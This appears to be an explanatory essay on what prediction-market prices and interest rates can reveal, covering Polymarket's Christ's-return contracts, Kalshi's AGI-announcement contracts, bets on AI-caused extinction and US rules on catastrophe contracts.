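Polymarket's 2025 contract on Christ's return resolved No after traders put about $3.3 million into it. Buying No paid 5.5% a year, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026), although that figure applies to people who bought in the spring, when Yes was expensive.

Polymarket then listed the same question for 2026. *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?* (Parry, 2026) reports that Yes traded between 1 and 4 cents for most of the year and that volume had passed $70 million by December. In early February, Yes rose to 4.7 cents for another reason. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026) traced the rise to a second market, on whether the first would pass 5%. People who had bet that it would pass could profit by buying Yes in the first market to push up its price.

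It's impossible to tell from the price alone how much each of these motives contributed, and interest would address only some of them. If Polymarket paid a Treasury rate on the contract, waiting would cost No holders almost nothing, and they could afford to push Yes closer to zero. But a trader who wanted to put her 97 cents into a better bet would still have to sell, since interest doesn't release the money.

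### Cheap contracts that resolve years away

In the earlier example, a contract resolves in five years and the event has a true probability of 2%. Suppose buyers overestimate small probabilities about as much as in Bürgi and colleagues' model, and Yes trades at 6 cents. This is only an illustration, because their estimates come from contracts within ten days of closing.

A trader who knows the true probability can buy No for 94 cents and expect 98 cents back. If she could earn 4% a year in bonds, she should expect to end up 14% behind the bonds if the contract pays no interest, and about 1.8% ahead if it pays 3.5%. That slight gain is about 0.35% a year before fees, and it comes with a 2% chance of losing the 94 cents.

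Many traders wouldn't take that risk for so little, and those willing to take it need a lot of money. When Yes trades at 6 cents, every $1,000 spent on it has to be matched by about $15,700 on No. Interest also does little to change buyers' behaviour, because a 6-cent Yes earns only about a fifth of a cent a year. That is unlikely to matter to someone who wants a long shot or thinks the event is three times as likely as it is.

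## What market prices can say about AGI dates and AI catastrophe

Kalshi's longer-dated AGI contracts trade closer to 50 cents than to a few cents, where long-shot bias costs buyers most. Their prices are still hard to read as forecasts of when AGI will arrive, partly because the contracts settle on something slightly different.

### Kalshi's two AGI series

One series is about when OpenAI will say it has reached AGI. The CFTC's record of *Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?* (2024) gives a certification date of 5 January 2024, nine months before Kalshi began paying interest. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page from Solflare, a crypto wallet that carries the market, gives the rules. The contract pays Yes if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI itself is the source for the outcome. The other series pays Yes if any company, public or private,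 makes such an announcement.

Neither series requires an AI system to pass a test, though other Kalshi contracts do. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his prediction* (2024) concerns an AI passing the Turing test by 2029, and *AISPIKE* settles on a model's score on a public leaderboard.

An AGI price therefore reflects traders' guesses about both the technology and what a company will say. A company might announce AGI early to impress investors, or avoid the term to keep regulators away. A few executives control the timing, and their staff may hear of it before the public does. The Information has described companies rushing to stop employees from betting on confidential information.

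The table shows prices from spring 2026. They are several months old, and opinion about AI can change a lot in that time.

| Deadline | OpenAI announces AGI (early April) | Any company announces AGI (28 March) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | |
| Before 2028 | 26% | |
| Before April 2028 | | 51% |
| Before July 2028 | | 48% |
| Before 2029 | | 56% |
| Before 2030 | 44% | 57% |
| Before 2031 | | 62% |

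The second column comes from Solflare and the third from PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026). By June the OpenAI contract for 2030 stood at 45 cents.

Other markets suggest how much the wording matters. In an article apparently from December 2025, The Information reported that traders on Manifold, a play-money site, thought AGI was as likely to arrive after 2036 as before it. A few months later, Kalshi's traders gave even odds that some company would announce AGI by spring 2028. The two groups may disagree about the technology, or they may agree about it but expect a company to claim AGI years before Manifold's users would accept the claim.

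### Thin trading

The price for July 2028 was lower than the price for April 2028. True probabilities can't fall as the deadline moves later, because any announcement made before April is also made before July. The other any-company prices are also odd. Taken literally, they give an 8% chance that the first announcement comes in the second half of 2028, 1% in 2029 and 5% in 2030.

At those prices, a trader could have bought Yes for July at 48 cents and No for April at 49. The pair would have cost 97 cents and paid at least $1 whatever happened. The guaranteed gain was only 3% over about two years, or 1.5% a year, so without interest she would have done better with a bond. Kalshi's interest would have raised her return to nearly 5% a year, enough to make the trade worthwhile.

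The trade may not have been available, though. In April 2026 one of the 2030 AGI contracts had an 8-cent bid-ask spread. With spreads like that, buying both sides of the pair would have cost more than $1. The contract also had only about $1,500 of open interest (the money behind unsettled contracts). A few hundred dollars could probably have moved its price by several cents, and its holders together would have earned about $50 a year in interest.

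Interest has a large effect on the theoretical no-trade band for the OpenAI contract, which had three and a half years left in June. The last column of the table starts from a price of 45 cents and shows which beliefs would give a trader no reason to buy either side.

| Alternative investment | Interest on the position | Width of the no-trade band | Beliefs that leave 45 cents alone |
|---|---|---|---|
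| Bonds at 4% | None | 13 cents | 37% to 52% |
| Bonds at 4% | 3.5% | 2 cents | 44% to 46% |
| Shares at 10% | 3.5% | 19 cents | 32% to 56% |

When Kalshi pays interest on positions, a trader who would otherwise hold bonds loses more to an 8-cent spread than to having her money tied up. The figures assume that she waits until the end of 2029. If OpenAI made its announcement earlier, Yes holders would presumably be paid early, while No holders always have to wait for the deadline. This difference should raise the price of Yes slightly.

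### What a dollar is worth after AGI

So far a dollar has counted the same whether or not the event happens. For AGI that may be badly wrong. Let q be the trader's probability of the event, a the value to her of an extra dollar if it happens, and b the value of an extra dollar if it doesn't. Leaving aside the wait, a Yes bought at price p gains 1 − p dollars in the first case and loses p dollars in the second. She is indifferent when

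q · a · (1 − p) = (1 − q) · b · p

which gives

p = q · a / (q · a + (1 − q) · b)

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives. If a dollar would matter equally to a trader with or without AGI, the most she will pay equals her probability of AGI. If she thinks AGI is 50% likely but would make everyone so rich that a dollar matters only a third as much, she will pay at most 25 cents. If a dollar would instead matter twice as much after AGI, she will pay up to 67 cents.

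Advanced AI could make an extra dollar either less or more useful. If AI produced great abundance, an extra dollar would matter less, as it already does to a rich person. But people who lost their wages to AI would need money more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason money could become more valuable. In its model, automation shifts income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share of that control depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so money held at that moment buys a claim on much of the later economy.

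With the same ratios, a price of 45 cents on the OpenAI contract fits a probability of 71% if a dollar is worth a third as much after the event and 29% if it is worth twice as much, a range that interest on positions does not narrow.

The range is probably too wide for Kalshi's contracts, because they settle on an announcement. The day after OpenAI declared AGI, the economy would be much the same, and a trader's winnings would buy about as much as they would have the day before. The distortion would be much larger for a contract that paid out only once AI had transformed the economy.

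### Payoffs that nobody can collect

Human extinction is the extreme case. A Yes on extinction pays only when nobody is left to spend the money, so a is zero and the formula gives a price of zero, whether the risk is one in a million or nine in ten. In practice the price might be a few cents, as it was for the contracts on the return of Jesus Christ, but for reasons that have little to do with the risk. Kalshi pays interest monthly, so a Yes holder could collect some before extinction, but a Yes worth 1 cent earns only about a thirtieth of a cent a year.

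One way around this is to pay the pessimist up front. In January 2017 Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks fears of AI are fanciful, paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then.

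Yudkowsky comes out ahead on average if the chance that AI ends the world, d, is above a break-even level that depends on the real (after-inflation) interest rate. At 2% a year, $100 grows to about $129 over the thirteen years. Caplan receives $200 with probability 1 − d, so the two sides break even when 200 × (1 − d) = 129, which makes d about 35%. The break-even chance would be 43% at a real rate of 1%, and zero at 5.5%, because money would double in thirteen years anyway.

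The bet does not show that Yudkowsky put the risk above 35%. He wrote in the comments that it did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", and that he wanted to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets by having him bet on the world's survival. The economist Scott Sumner asked whether the bet was "really just a loan". Someone who could borrow $100 at a real rate of 2% would owe $129 in 2030 instead of $200, so the loan would be the better deal regardless of the probability of doom. Caplan himself called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

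The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to repay. If Caplan had seen a one-in-five chance of default, his break-even probability of doom would have fallen from 35% to about 19%. An exchange normally deals with this risk by collecting the full stake at the start, but if Yudkowsky had to leave $200 with a clearing house until 2030, he would have less money to spend before the end of the world than if he had never made the bet.

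*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second, similar bet. Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will owe $500, again adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Doubling in under four years implies a real interest rate of at least 19%. If money elsewhere earns 2%, Colburn comes out ahead on average only if the chance of doom is above roughly 46%. Few people would borrow on those terms for purely financial reasons, so the bet is some evidence that Colburn's belief is sincere, though he may also have valued the publicity.

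### Interest rates as a forecast

The bond market lets people make a similar trade on a vast scale. Anyone who expects the world to end can borrow now and spend the money, much as Yudkowsky did. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this idea in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum to ask what investors believe about AI, and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

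Their argument covers both good and bad outcomes. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save for the future. If they expect it to kill them, saving is pointless. Either way they save less and borrow more, which drives up real interest rates. A textbook version of the relationship is

r = ρ + θg + h

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, θ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people grow richer, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. With θ equal to 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would add 8 percentage points to the interest rate. A yearly extinction risk of 3% would add about 3.

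Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

The method has an advantage over an event contract because far more money is at stake and nobody has to define AGI or collect a payout after a catastrophe. But it depends on people borrowing and spending when they expect doom. Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years. Borrowers may reasonably worry about the futures in which they survive, because they would still owe the money. Ordinary lenders also look at income and collateral, which limits how far a frightened minority can push up rates.

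Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) challenges the growth half of the argument, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing". In the formula, growth raises interest rates by making future dollars less useful, so the kind of growth matters. If AI mostly made existing goods cheaper, people might soon have as much of them as they want, and extra dollars would be less useful. But if AI offered treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them, and rates could stay low even with AGI close.

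If Maresca's model is right, by contrast, low interest rates are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon. In the model, one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16% before the technology arrives when wealth determines who controls AI labour, compared with about 3% when it doesn't.

*What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tested the theory by looking at bond yields around the release of new AI models. If a release makes investors expect transformative AI sooner, yields should rise. The paper reported that yields on 10- to 30-year Treasury bonds instead typically fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point around releases in 2023 and 2024.

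The 2025 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi) gives two readings that fit the standard model. Investors might have lowered their growth forecasts, or they might have come to see extreme outcomes, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, as less likely. Both would make sense if the new models had disappointed people.

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 releases by four leading labs from November 2022 to December 2025. It finds that yields fell mainly around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast, which makes it harder to believe that yields fell because investors were disappointed. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors may take transformative AI seriously. But the simple theory predicts that yields should rise on such news, and *Market Beliefs about Open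 vs. Closed AI* (2025) calls the fall a puzzle. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, co-written by the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, also questions whether falling yields mean that investors have become more pessimistic about growth.

One possible explanation is that people who fear for their wages save more, which pushes yields down. If so, short timelines could raise rates through one channel and lower them through another, and a low rate would be weak evidence about the date of AGI. The bond data suggest that investors react to AI news. Turning that reaction into a probability requires an agreed model of saving, and economists still disagree about whether short timelines increase or reduce saving.

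### Contracts on survivable harms

Traders can also bet on events that people would live through. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* pays Yes holders if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses the development or training of any model, or other AI research, for safety reasons before a set date. Winners could spend the money in a normal economy, so the price should be much closer to the probability of a pause.

The price of a contract on an AI pause is hard to convert into a probability of catastrophe. A rising price could mean that traders see more danger, or that they expect companies to be more careful, which would make a catastrophe less likely. Contracts on actual damage, such as an AI accident that kills a thousand people, would be easier to interpret, but one would still need to know how often smaller accidents lead to an enormous one, and no market price provides that. Some catastrophes might come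 without a smaller accident first, and some accidents might frighten governments into preventing worse ones.

Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a broader version based on the economy. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, and wins $5,000 if one of several large changes happens by the end of 2044. One of them is a year in which real world output is at least four times an earlier level. Caplan decides whether it is plausible that the conditions have been met. This works between two people who trust each other but would not suit an exchange.

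### Would US rules allow a catastrophe contract?

The statute on event contracts does not mention AI. It lets the CFTC block a contract it judges harmful to the public, but only if the contract involves war, terrorism, assassination, gaming, illegal activity, or a similar activity that the agency has named by rule. An accident caused by an AI system doesn't obviously fit any of these categories, unless someone broke the law in causing it.

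In June 2026 the CFTC proposed to define "involve" more precisely. Cleary Gottlieb's memo *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)* (2026) explains that a contract would involve a listed activity, such as war, only if its settlement depended on something that happens within that activity. A contract on the volume of goods shipped along a route would not involve war merely because fighting could reduce traffic.

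The proposal is stricter about neutrally worded contracts that several causes could trigger. If one of those causes is terrorism, assassination or war, the CFTC would treat the contract as involving that activity unless its terms clearly exclude it. A contract on a million deaths caused by AI would probably fall under this rule, since a terrorist could use AI to design a pathogen and an army could lose control of autonomous weapons. Kalshi could exclude these cases, but the price would then leave out some of the most important risks.

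A contract that did involve a listed activity would not be banned automatically. The CFTC would weigh its value for hedging and information against the risk of manipulation, the difficulty of verifying the outcome and any incentive to cause violence or fail to prevent it. Insurers could plausibly use an AI disaster contract to hedge, but investigators might argue for years about whether AI caused the disaster. The problem is worse for extinction, since nobody would be left to verify the outcome.

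Under the proposal, Kalshi could still certify a contract itself and start trading without advance permission. The CFTC would have ten days from the listing to open a review, which could last 90 days. During the review, the agency could ask Kalshi to suspend trading but could not force it to. If the CFTC issued no order in that time, the contract could stay listed, so the buyer of a ten-year contract would face most of the risk from such a review in the first few months.
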